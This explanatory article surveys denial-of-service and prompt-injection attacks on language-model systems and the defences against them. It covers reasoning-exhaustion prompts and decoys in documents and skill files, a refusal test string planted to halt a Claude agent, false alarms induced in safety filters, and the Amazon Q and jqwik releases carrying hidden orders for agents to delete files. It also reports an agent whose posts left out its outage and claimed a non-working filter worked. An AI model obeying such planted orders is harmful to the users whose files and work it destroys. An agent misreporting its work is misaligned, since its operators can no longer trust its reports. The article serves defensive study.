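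The operator's settings partly determine how large such an increase can be. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. If an attack always makes the model generate output up to the limit, doubling the limit doubles the reported increase, even though the attack is no better.

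### Short prompts from ordinary accounts

Three more recent studies tested attackers who can only send text to the target model and read its replies.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for 20-token prompts that would make eight models write until they reached a limit of 4,096 tokens. The models ranged from Meta's small Llama 3.2 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search succeeded on all eight, and cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 10 cents for Gemini. But prompts made for one model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, so an attacker would usually have to repeat the search for each target.

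*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing attacks that make models write too much. It measures output against the model's context window, the amount of text the model is designed to handle at once. The stronger attack made Microsoft's Phi-3-mini write 2.7 times its window on average, or about 11,000 tokens, and 46% of runs reached the 16,384-token limit. Without the attack, the average was about 2,700 tokens and 2.3% of runs reached the limit. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model never reached it. All the models were small and open, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial ones.

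Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, did test commercial models. They assumed an attacker with one or more flat-fee subscriptions who prepares the prompts on open models and then sends them to the target. Across ten models, prompts averaging 60 tokens drew about 17,100 tokens each, and prompts averaging 181 tokens drew about 18,800. The table compares the longer prompts with two kinds of ordinary request, in average tokens written:

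| Model | Simple factual question | Competition maths problem | ReasoningBomb prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| All ten models | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The attack drew 16 times as many tokens as a factual question but only 1.6 times as many as a competition problem. Liu and colleagues also report an "amplification" of 287 to 1 for the shorter prompts. Gu and colleagues point out that this figure compares the reply with the attacker's prompt, not with a normal reply. The competition problems, which are not attacks, score 97 to 1 on the same measure.

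The ReasoningBomb prompts are coherent puzzles that look like something a curious user might ask. A puzzle can make a model reason for a long time even if people don't find it hard. In tests on three reasoning models, Kumar and colleagues found that a simple Sudoku took 21,080 tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. The researchers suggest that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps they can check, because they try again after each failed check.

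### The effect on other users

A long reply delays everyone who shares the server. Li and colleagues ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards and sent it ten of their prompts a minute, a rate that commercial services commonly allow. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so it was soon processing around 40 at once. After about eight minutes and 80 prompts, the cards ran out of memory and many requests failed. A large provider has far more hardware, and the team did not try to overload a commercial service.

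Liu and colleagues simulated a more powerful server with eight data-centre processors. The server handled one request at a time and allowed replies of up to 32,000 tokens. When 10% of requests were malicious, they took up 64% of the computing time, and the server completed half as many ordinary requests per minute. When only 1% were malicious, they still took up 21% of the time.

These shares are high partly because the ordinary users in the simulation asked only simple factual questions. The averages in the table imply that if those users had all submitted competition problems, the same 10% of requests would have used about 15% of the time. Many real servers also process requests together in batches, which lets short replies finish while a long one continues. In an experiment on such servers cited by Gu and colleagues, long replies alone did less harm than attacks aimed at the memory and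 scheduling that all users share.

### Decoys in documents that a model reads

In the OverThink attack, an outsider adds an unrelated problem to a web page or file, along with a pretext for solving it. When an innocent user's model reads the page or file, it spends extra reasoning on the problem but still answers the user's question. This is a form of prompt injection in which the extra reasoning is the payload.

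In one example, a user asked what year the first human landed on Mars. The model used 384 reasoning tokens to answer that no one has landed there when its context included a clean encyclopedia article, and 10,624 to give the same answer when the article contained a decoy. The user would notice only a delay. If the user has a flat-fee subscription, the company running the chatbot pays for the extra tokens.

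Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on larger sets of questions. Their most widely quoted result is a 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens for OpenAI's o1, on questions that normally took it about 160. The increase was 13-fold on another set that normally took it 570. The decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the multiples differ almost entirely because the first set normally needed less reasoning. Accuracy on these two sets did not fall.

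The attack also worked on coding agents. The most effective place for a decoy was a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A decoy there increased reasoning 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, an open-source agent running the Kimi K2.6 model. The agents' programs still passed every test. Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust of the three, but its non-reasoning output, which users would also pay for, rose more than fourfold because agents wrote extra files to solve the decoy.

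Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, which came out 16 months earlier.

Related attacks poison other material that models read. *CODE* (2026) poisons the document collections that companies connect to their models. Gu and colleagues describe another case, in which altered descriptions of an agent's tools led it to make chains of tool calls that exceeded 60,000 tokens and cost up to 658 times as much as normal, although the agent still completed its task.

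### Output caps and what they cost

The most dependable defence is a hard limit on the number of tokens in a reply. Like a cap on decompression, it works even if the attack goes undetected. It even stops a model that an attacker has altered to never produce a stop token. Telling the model to reason briefly is less dependable, because the model may not follow the instruction. Developers can also train models to reason less. One method that Gu and colleagues cite cut the reasoning on school maths problems from 741 tokens to 225 with almost no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't cap the amount of reasoning a hostile prompt can cause.

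A hard cap on reasoning can also stop a model from solving difficult problems, which need long reasoning too. A cap of 8,000 tokens would cut the reasoning on an average ReasoningBomb prompt by more than half, but it would also cut off the average competition problem, which takes about 12,000. The user might then pay for thousands of tokens of reasoning and get no answer. For DeepSeek R1, the averages are about 18,100 tokens for the competition problems and 21,500 for the attack, so a cap high enough for most of the competition problems would save very few tokens.

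Low caps may not be enough on a weak server either. On the four graphics cards, Li and colleagues found that a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference and that the service still slowed markedly with a cap of 256. Only a cap of 128 tokens, about a paragraph, kept it stable. On the stronger server that Liu and colleagues simulated, reducing the cap from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 cut the loss of ordinary traffic from 50% to 28%.

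A token limit does the least harm when the operator knows how long a good answer should be. A translation system, for example, can stop at a small multiple of the original text's length. The operator of a general assistant can't know how hard the next question will be, but the system can estimate this from the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the user's words alone, since a decoy puzzle in a fetched page could otherwise inflate it. A limit of 2,000 tokens would have been ample for the question about Mars and would have kept the model from using 10,000 on the decoy. An estimate based on the user's words gives no protection when the user sends the puzzle directly.

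### Budgets and scheduling

Many subscriptions limit the number of messages, which is a poor measure of cost when one message can use 50 times as many tokens as another. At ten requests a minute, a single account could send the 10,000 requests in the example bill in under 17 hours. A daily budget of one million tokens would stop the account after 50 requests, which would cost $50 on Fable 5. An attacker can open more accounts, but has to pay for each one unless the service is free.

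Per-user budgets work less well against decoys in documents, because the tokens count against the victim's budget. A poisoned page could use up a developer's budget for the day, which is itself a denial of service. Agents also need a limit on the whole task, since a long chain of tool calls can become expensive even if every reply is short.

Scheduling limits how long one request can hold up the others. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that let each request produce 1,024 tokens, then saved its progress and moved it to the back of the queue. This kept a server running during a single-user attack that otherwise overwhelmed it. Long legitimate tasks took longer, but a slower answer is usually better than one cut off by a token cap. The scheduler doesn't reduce the total number of tokens the provider has to produce, and an attacker with many accounts can still fill the queue.

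### Detection

Liu and colleagues tested two filters on their own attack prompts. The first examined the request, using a test for unnatural text and a second language model as a judge, and flagged 0.2% of the attacks. The second judged the first 2,000 tokens of the reply and flagged 1.3%. Together they flagged 1.6% of the attacks, compared with 1.1% of genuine competition problems. The same filters caught every prompt from two older methods, one of which produces gibberish. Better detectors may be possible, but a filter that reads only the request has little evidence of an attack when the prompt looks like a reasonable puzzle.

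Kumar and colleagues tested three commercial or open-source guardrails, and none flagged any of their decoys, which contain nothing offensive or forbidden. The guardrails missed them even though a decoy in a document should be easier to recognise, because it has nothing to do with the user's question. Having another model rewrite the page first worked much better. Generic decoys had increased reasoning sixfold, and rewriting brought it below the normal level. Decoys written to fit the page still caused a 1.5-fold increase.

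Kumar and colleagues nevertheless call the existing defences largely ineffective, partly because accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50% after rewriting. That drop is weak evidence, because accuracy in the same test rose from 60% to 100% when the attack ran with no defence. A decoy is unlikely to improve a model's answers, so the accuracy figures are probably very noisy. Rewriting does cost money, however, because the company pays for a second model to process every page, including the harmless ones.

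## The test string that stopped Claude

Until spring 2026, one line of text could stop Anthropic's Claude models from answering. Anthropic had published the line in its instructions for developers. It consisted of a label in capital letters and a 64-character code, so no one would write it by accident.

Developers needed the test string because Claude's replies can end abruptly. Many applications display a reply while the model is still writing it, and Anthropic's classifiers, which check conversations for material that breaks the company's rules, can cut the reply off partway. The application then has half an answer and no explanation to show the user. Without the string, developers who wanted to test how their software handled this had to write a request that broke the rules and hope the classifiers caught it. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation offered the string as a way to get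 a refusal on demand.

The string stopped Claude wherever it appeared in the model's context, no matter who had put it there. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists support tickets, wiki pages, program logs and shared chats among the places where an outsider could leave it for a Claude-based system to read. The string contained no instructions, unlike the Amazon Q and jqwik releases, which included text telling AI agents to delete files. Training Claude to ignore instructions in documents would therefore probably not have helped.

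Reading the string once could also block every later reply in a conversation. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the application resends the whole conversation with each new message. If Claude fetched a page containing the string, every later request contained it too. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused turn, and warned that Claude would otherwise keep refusing. An application that simply retried would send the same string and get the same refusal.

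### Tom's outage

In March 2026 an AI agent called Tom, built on Claude, began editing Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist. Volunteers recognised its writing as AI-generated on 6 March, and the agent confirmed it was an AI, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Wikipedia prohibits using AI to write new articles from scratch. An editor used the test string against the agent, which stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

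*The Refusal String Attack* is an account of the outage by TomWikiAssist (Tom), the agent it affected. The string was on Tom's talk page, where Wikipedia editors leave each other messages, alongside the comment "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch". Tom's software fetched that page in its scheduled runs, and each time the session ended without an error message. From outside, this looked like a timeout or an ordinary bug. The first clue was a series of usage policy violations in the logs, which suggested that Tom was doing something wrong.

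Tom and its operator therefore removed the Wikipedia task, but the runs kept failing. The replayed history was probably the reason, because Tom mentions in its post that earlier runs had left the string in its saved context. Finding the cause took twelve hours of debugging. The operator then changed the program to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the saved context.

The Wikipedian's independent account supports the main points. An editor posted the string again some days later, and it had no effect. The editor searched the program's public change history and found evidence that the operator had altered the code between the two attempts. The agent is the only source for the twelve hours and the order of the debugging, and its writing leaves things out. In *The Interrogation*, a post of 12 March (TomWikiAssist, 2026), the agent wrote that the string did not affect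 its responses. That was probably true by then, but the post did not mention the outage.

The agent also submitted a filter to NanoClaw, the open-source program it ran on. In *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (clawtom, 2026), the agent wrote that the filter had caught the string on Wikipedia. A reviewer found that the filter had no effect. It removed the string from the fetched text but returned the result under a label that the surrounding software ignored, so the model still received the original. If Tom was running the same code it submitted, the operator's separate change must have fixed the problem. The agent corrected the label the next day. Running the filter once on a page that contained the string would have revealed the mistake.

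The reviewer also objected that small changes to the string would get it past an exact-match filter. This matters less here than with most filters, because an altered string might not have stopped Claude either.

Tom's operator was unlikely to see the failure in an error count. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* now warns developers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so they need to monitor refusals separately.

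### Keeping Claude off a website

The blogger Aphyr, annoyed by spam from language models, added the string to every page of their blog so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read one of those pages.

In Aphyr's tests, Claude ignored the string in a page's header and in ordinary paragraphs, and stopped only when the string was inside the HTML tag that marks computer code. Aphyr didn't explain why, but the cause may be how the page was converted before it reached the model. Many tools convert web pages to a simplified format that uses underscores to mark italics. To preserve literal underscores, they put a backslash before each one in ordinary text but not in code. The string contained underscores, so the added backslashes might have kept it from matching outside the code tag. Aphyr also found that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the live one, and expected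 the change to take a few days to have an effect.

A site owner has more right to turn Claude away than a stranger has to stop someone else's agent. But the method was crude because it ended the visitor's whole conversation, including any unrelated work, when blocking access to the one page would have been enough.

One reader complained that publicising the trick would ruin it. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted it kept secret should ask Anthropic to remove it from the documentation. By 13 May 2026 the string was gone from Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*. Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of that month and the string no longer worked.

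### EICAR and antivirus software that deletes harmless data

TomWikiAssist compares the string to the EICAR test file, a short, harmless file that antivirus programs are designed to flag. It lets users check that a scanner works without handling a real virus. The agent points out that people normally run EICAR on their own machines, whereas somebody else had put the string where Tom would read it.

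EICAR also has a narrower trigger than Claude's string, which had no restriction on its position or the surrounding text. Under EICAR's specification, scanners should flag the test text only at the start of a file that contains almost nothing else, so they should ignore it in the middle of a long log or a folder of email.

Antivirus programs recognise malware by its signature, typically a pattern of bytes, and may delete or lock away any file that contains that pattern, even a harmless one. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger and colleagues (2017) worked out signatures from four commercial products and showed that an attacker could make a victim's scanner delete harmless data, such as stored email, by getting one of these patterns into it. If a mail program keeps a whole folder in one file, the user could lose every message in the folder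 because of a single email.

If a safety mechanism stops a system whenever certain content appears, anyone who can supply that content can stop the system. The damage depends on how much stops with it. Aphyr's visitors lost one conversation, but Tom's operator lost every scheduled run.

### False alarms in AI safety filters

The test string was designed to cause a refusal every time. Safety filters also make mistakes, and an attacker can search for text that triggers these mistakes. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) did this with Llama Guard, Meta's family of models that label requests as safe or unsafe. They assumed an attacker could insert a few words into the template that a user's software adds to every request, for instance by exploiting a flaw in that software.

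About 30 characters of seemingly harmless text made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of legitimate requests. The seven tested versions of the attack succeeded on average 76% of the time against the first Llama Guard and 93% of the time against Llama Guard 3, so the newer filter was easier to trigger.

Those attacks used the filter's weights, which commercial providers usually keep private. Without the weights, the researchers could still make Llama Guard 3 block up to 87% of requests, but they could make GPT-4o refuse at most 16%. Text prepared on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time. GPT-4o may be more resistant because it is a much larger model that interprets the whole request, while Llama Guard 3 is a small, single-purpose filter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects a model, but GPT-4o does not reason at length before it answers.

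Anyone who can edit a victim's template could also do more serious damage. But a false alarm has the advantage of looking like a mistake by an overcautious filter, so the victim may not suspect an attack. Other researchers have found ways to cause refusals without access to the victim's software.

- *Documents:* *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) examines systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. A planted document could stop such a system from answering one chosen question. The system retrieved the document more than 97% of the time for that question and never for unrelated ones. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) describes documents that set off safety refusals in several models, because the models' safety training is similar.
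- *Images:* *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) considers an attacker who posts photographs of pets or landscapes with changes too small to see. Anyone who downloads one and uploads it to an image-editing service could get a rejection for violent or sexual content. The innocent user delivers the payload and may also face a penalty from the service.

False alarms are common even without an attacker. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that one filter blocked 76% to 81% of harmless requests chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones. It also notes that the image experiment started with pictures the filter had already passed, so the low false-alarm rate on unaltered pictures (at most 0.4%) is weak evidence of how often false alarms occur in everyday use.

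People who defend computer networks are particularly likely to get refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral requests, even when the work was defensive. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system more secure. Stating that the work was authorised made a refusal more likely. If ordinary security vocabulary can cause a refusal, an attacker may not need specially prepared text.

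### When the safety check itself stops

A refusal does more harm when the system was supposed to be checking something. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes malware containing text meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyse it. Cohen's team at JFrog gave the file to several models. Claude refused however the team ran it, and Gemini refused through its developer interface but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen all read the whole file and identified the malware.

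In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the malicious code when the safety filter replaced its answer with a refusal. The malware would get through only if the scanning system treated a missing answer as a clean result. Cohen recommends sending any refused file to another kind of analysis. Conventional detection methods still work on this malware, according to the analysis quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). Olejnik gives similar advice about the test string in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*. The software should mark an audit that stopped early "assessment incomplete", because its record can look like that of a finished one.

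An attacker can also keep a check from reaching a verdict by making it run too long. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, language models that examine each action an agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. Hostile text in a document made guardrails write 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. In one system where several agents shared a guardrail, delays grew by up to 148 times, and one poisoned document could hold up all the agents. Older attacks, such as OverThink's decoy puzzles, increased token counts by no more than 20%, because a guardrail mostly treats a puzzle as material to inspect rather than a task to complete.

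Capping the guardrail's tokens ends the delay, but the operator must then choose whether to let the unchecked action through (failing open) or block it and so stop the agent (failing closed). A mail administrator faces the same choice when a virus scan times out. More capable guardrails did not solve the problem, and some reasoned for even longer.

### Fallbacks

Systems can avoid part of this dilemma by having a fallback, suited to the task, for when a check refuses or times out. An assistant summarising ten web pages can drop the page that caused the refusal, tell the user and finish the other nine. A malware scanner should hold the file until another method has examined it. Frichette recommends removing the refused text before any retry, alerting staff to a sudden rise in refusals, and handing over to a person or a fixed rule if Claude won't answer. Separating the program that fetches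 outside text from the one that reasons about it also limits how much a refusal can stop.

Anthropic now offers to retry a refused request on another Claude model, according to its *Refusals and fallback* documentation. It matches each model's safeguards to that model's capabilities, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that the strongest one refuses. Anthropic acknowledges in the documentation that harmless work in security, biology and machine learning can set off the classifiers.

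Switching to a fallback model makes a false alarm less damaging, but an attacker can still exploit one. After a refusal, the service may send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so planted text could leave the user with a weaker model. Some kinds of refusal have no recommended fallback. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands, so an attacker who caused enough refusals at once could still bring a service down.

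Users also need to know when a fallback has happened. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it hid a safeguard that affected requests for help with developing advanced AI models. After criticism, the company announced that those requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal (Fortune, 2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, but called hiding this one "the wrong tradeoff". Tom's case supports that conclusion. The editor who posted the string could tell that it had worked because the agent went quiet, but the operator was given no reason for the failure and spent twelve hours looking for one.

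Anthropic could disable the test string without making Claude much less safe, because the string was never a way to detect harmful content. Developers could still test their software by imitating a refusal in their own code. A provider could also offer the test as a setting that developers send separately from the conversation, so that text on a web page can't trigger it.

Removing the classifiers would also end their false alarms, but it would let through the dangerous requests they are meant to stop. Making a filter harder to set off can have nearly the same result. When Zhang and colleagues tested existing defences against their attack on Llama Guard, some defences left the filter catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests while still blocking more than 10% of harmless ones.

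## Amazon Q and jqwik, two releases that told AI agents to delete files

Unlike the test string, which stopped Claude without containing any instructions, two software releases contained plain-English instructions for AI agents to delete files. In July 2025 an intruder added one to Amazon Q, a coding assistant. In May 2026 the developer of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, added one to the text that the library prints. Nobody has confirmed that either instruction destroyed anything.

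### How the order got into Amazon Q

Programmers had installed the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps the extension's code in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can propose a change, but only accounts with write permission can add one.

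AWS built and tested the code automatically with its CodeBuild service, which logged in to GitHub using an access token, a kind of digital key. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes this token as "inappropriately scoped". It allowed its holder to change the code as well as read it.

CodeBuild also built changes that strangers had proposed, which can involve running their code. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that such a build could expose the access token. AWS (2025) investigated and found that an intruder had already stolen the token this way and could use it to add code to the extension without anyone's approval.

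Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together what happened next from a public archive of GitHub activity. All times are UTC.

1. On the morning of 13 July, a user called lkmanka58 posted a complaint in the repository that Amazon Q was deceptive and did not work.
2. At 19:26 another account, atonaamz, added what looked like a harmless backup file.
3. At 20:10 lkmanka58 changed a command in that file. The new command started Amazon Q's command-line tool, gave it the deletion order, and let it use all its tools without asking the user.
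4. At 20:30 lkmanka58 changed the script that packages the extension, so that it would fetch the altered file and put it in the finished product. The script did this only for production releases, so test builds stayed clean.
5. At 20:29 on 17 July, AWS released version 1.84.0 with the malicious code in it.
6. At 23:21 on 18 July, a correction removed the change to the script. Version 1.85.0 followed at 03:58 on 19 July.

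The malicious version was therefore the current release for about 31.5 hours. As in XZ Utils, the payload sat in a file that reviewers had little reason to open, and the build process put it into the product. The change to the script also had the same description as a genuine change by atonaamz. Zenity Labs could not tell whether atonaamz was part of the attack or a bystander whose work gave the intruder cover.

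The order, a few sentences of English, was to return the computer to "a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported. The assistant was to keep going until it had finished, and to log what it deleted on the same computer.

Most prompt injections reach a model as outside text, but the altered extension would have passed its order to Amazon Q as the user's own request. Training a model to prioritize its user's instructions would therefore have helped little.

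### Discovery and withdrawal

404 Media made the attack public on 23 July. AWS published a bulletin that evening, writing that someone had "attempted" to change the code. By 25 July, AWS had revised the bulletin to acknowledge that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension.

AWS's bulletins do not give the date when the company found out. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, writes that researchers alerted AWS on 23 July and that the clean version came out the next day. The release date can't be right, since the GitHub records put the release on 19 July and the bulletin of 23 July already mentions it. Three people reviewed the correction of 18 July, which Zenity Labs found unusual for the project. Somebody at AWS had probably recognised a problem by then, several days before customers heard of it.

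AWS replaced the stolen credentials and withdrew version 1.84.0. Its bulletin asked customers to remove every copy, including versions modified by other developers, but a spokesperson told Toulas's publication that customers could install the new version "as an added precaution".

### Whether the order was meant to fail

AWS attributes the lack of damage to a syntax error, a mistake in the form of the code that stops the computer from running it. But some users reported that the code had run on their machines. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, a catalogue entry for the flaw, reconciles the two accounts. The added code did run when the editor loaded the extension, but the error kept it from successfully calling the Amazon Q command-line tool, so the model never received the instruction to delete files.

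The intruder told 404 Media that the failure was deliberate and that the code was "a wiper designed to be defective", meant to expose Amazon's poor security and to see whether the company would admit to it. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* also describes the error as "likely intentional".

Some evidence supports the intruder's claim that the failure was deliberate, but it doesn't settle the question. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, told The Stack that the intruder had studied the build scripts, waited for a Sunday and kept the deletion order out of the main code. An elementary mistake in the one line that mattered would be out of character. But the code was set to run only in a production release, which makes it hard to test beforehand, and careful programmers make syntax errors too. The intruder also had an obvious reason to call the failure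 deliberate once the attack was public. And a harmless warning could have displayed a message without giving detailed instructions on what to delete.

Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, doubted that the company could know that no customer had lost anything, because the only record of any deletions would have been on the customer's own computer, where AWS couldn't look. But every customer received the same faulty code, so if the error blocked the call on one machine, it should have blocked it on the others, and AWS could establish that by reading the code.

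The intruder had stolen access to two repositories, the second of which holds a set of components for Microsoft's .NET platform. Bargury asked AWS to publish when the theft took place, what else the access token allowed, and how long its repositories had been exposed. These questions are harder to answer from the code of one release. An intruder who could add an instruction to delete files could also have made changes that were harder to notice.

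Even a correctly written version might not have wiped many computers, because it needed the Amazon Q command-line tool to be present and the model to comply. 404 Media judged the actual risk to be low.

### A stolen key or an AI attack

Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the security company Chainguard, told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait." He blames long-lived access tokens and missing checks on who can change the main code. An intruder able to alter an official release could have added ordinary deletion code, which would have been more reliable than instructions that a language model might not follow.

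That is a fair account of how the attack succeeded, and AWS's advice is consistent with it. AWS recommends that customers stop automatically building changes submitted by strangers and withdraw write permission wherever a build doesn't need it. A stolen token that could only read the repository would have been useless for this attack. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the packaging script would have been another obstacle, provided that CodeBuild's token could not override the requirement. AWS had four days to notice the change before the release.

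The model made more difference to what the attacker had to write. The payload described a result and left the steps to an agent that had the user's permissions. It didn't name the victim's files or work out where the cloud resources were.

AWS had not found all the weaknesses in its build system. In August 2025, according to Wiz's *CodeBreach*, the security company's researchers bypassed a faulty check on who could start a build. They found the same fault in four AWS repositories, including the one that produces AWS's JavaScript components, which Wiz had found in 66% of cloud environments. They gained administrator access to that repository, stopped there and told AWS, which corrected the check within 48 hours. AWS examined its logs and concluded that nobody else had used the fault.

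### A message that terminals erased

Programmers use the jqwik library to check that a program behaves correctly on many automatically generated inputs. Version 1.10.0 came from its sole developer, Johannes Link, not from an intruder. He published it on 25 May 2026 through Maven Central, the main public registry for Java components. The new version added seven lines, in a function whose name indicated that it printed a message for coding agents.

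The message told the reader to disregard earlier instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. It depended on a difference between the two ways a computer can handle a program's output.

1. A programmer, or an agent asked to repair a failing program, runs the tests.
2. The library prints the order, followed by control codes that mean "erase this line and go back to its start".
3. If the output goes to a terminal, the window in which people type commands, the terminal obeys the codes. The order disappears too quickly for anyone to read it.
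4. If another program captures the output, it usually saves the characters without obeying the codes. The order stays in the log, between the number of tests run and the heading for the results.
5. An agent's software typically captures output in this second way and adds it to the model's context.

A person watching the terminal would therefore see different text from an agent reading the log of the same test run.

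Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the line in a log two days after the release. An automatic tool had proposed the new version as a routine update. Batllet first suspected someone had tampered with the library, then examined the compiled file and found that the message was part of it. Claude Code, which Batllet was using, pointed out the instruction and did not follow it.

No agent is known to have carried out the order. According to the headline of Jacobs's *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, the trick "almost worked", but the article draws on Batllet's report of an agent that ignored it.

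If an agent had obeyed, most programmers could have restored any tests saved in earlier versions of their code, but tests written since the last save might have been lost. An agent that interpreted "code" broadly could also have deleted far more than the tests.

### What scanners and proof of origin could check

Malware scanners for software packages look for suspicious actions, such as contacting an unknown server, changing files or running a script during installation, and for scrambled text that might conceal such actions. The jqwik message was 68 characters of ordinary English, and the library only printed it, which is normal behavior for a test library. A separate program, the agent, would have deleted the files, using permissions its owner had given it.

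In earlier protests by open-source developers, the harmful action was in the package's own code, so a scanner had more to find. In January 2022 the developer of two widely used JavaScript packages, colors and faker, put endless loops in them. That March another package, node-ipc, began to overwrite files on computers with Russian or Belarusian IP addresses.

Proof of origin didn't help either. Some registries and build systems keep signed records of who built a package and from which source code, so that users can detect a substitute. Such a record would have been accurate for jqwik 1.10.0, because the rightful developer wrote the message and published it in the normal way. Many projects also store a cryptographic fingerprint of each package they use and refuse any file that doesn't match. *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* points out that this couldn't catch the change, because the file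 with the message was the official release. Keeping the previous version would have avoided the message, but only until someone accepted the update.

Amazon Q 1.84.0 also came from its rightful publisher, so it would have passed a check of its origin. A code scanner had slightly more evidence in this case, since the packaging script fetched an extra file and the extension started another program with every permission granted. Both are unusual enough to investigate. But development tools often fetch files and start programs, and a scanner would still have had to interpret an English sentence to determine what the program was told to do.

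A scanner that searches for phrases such as "disregard previous instructions" would have caught jqwik, but an attacker can reword the request. The scanner would also flag every article that quotes the phrase, including news reports about jqwik that printed the order in full.

### Link's defence and the users' objections

Link regards generative AI as unethical. Ars Technica's *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* quotes an earlier essay in which Link objects to its energy use, electronic waste, misinformation and treatment of intellectual property. Link believes a software project has the right to oppose generative AI, and called the message "openly communicated resistance" in the discussion that Batllet started.

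jqwik's source code was public, and the original release notes strongly discouraged using the library with coding agents, but they didn't mention the order or the codes that hid it from human readers. Link added both to the notes after Batllet's complaint, explaining that the codes were there to spare human readers the distraction. Until then, someone who had accepted the automatic update on the first day would have had to read the code to find out what it did.

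Batllet objected to a destructive order that came with no warning and no way to turn it off, not to developers who want to keep AI agents away from their work. Batllet argued that the order would harm "the human operator downstream whose work the agent destroys". Batllet had asked Link for any of three changes, which were an explanation in the documentation, a setting to disable the message, or a harmless message in its place. Link added the explanation. Batllet then removed jqwik from the project.

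Other participants called the message childish, and one questioned whether it was legal everywhere. Link told Ars Technica that threats were coming "from many sides" and declined to comment further before consulting a lawyer.

The message also had supporters. OSNews' *Open source project contains hidden instruction for “AI” agents* argues that people who let an AI add someone else's code to their work, without knowing what the code does, have themselves to blame. This is partly right, since an agent that deletes files because of a line in a test log is unsafe to run unsupervised. But the criticism doesn't fit Batllet, who found the message. Batllet's project already used jqwik, and Batllet traced the line to its source within two days of the release. The argument also doesn't explain why the message had to demand deletion. A request to stop and inform the user would have discouraged agents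 just as clearly, and an agent that obeyed it would only have delayed its owner's work.

By the afternoon of 29 May, the jqwik website was advising people not to use version 1.10.0, according to Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection*. Its replacement, version 1.10.1, came with a clause against use by AI. The new version still prints an instruction for agents on every test run, but the instruction is less destructive and people can see it by default, which removes most of the disguise. A programmer who sees the line can decide whether to keep the library, which the erasing codes had prevented.

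### How common hidden instructions are on the web

Two surveys published in the same week of April 2026 searched public web pages for similar text. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) used Common Crawl, an archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. The researchers first searched for well-known phrases, such as requests to ignore instructions. They then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand.

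Most of the initial matches were harmless text about prompt injection from research papers, security articles and teaching material. The real attempts included pranks, such as hidden instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners asked AI tools to include useful context in their summaries, and businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. One site lured AI readers to a page that never stopped sending text, which wastes a visitor's resources, like the compression bombs that Ibrahim served to bots.

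A smaller group of pages was malicious. A few tried to obtain private data, and several contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and that most of the authors were individuals running experiments or playing pranks.
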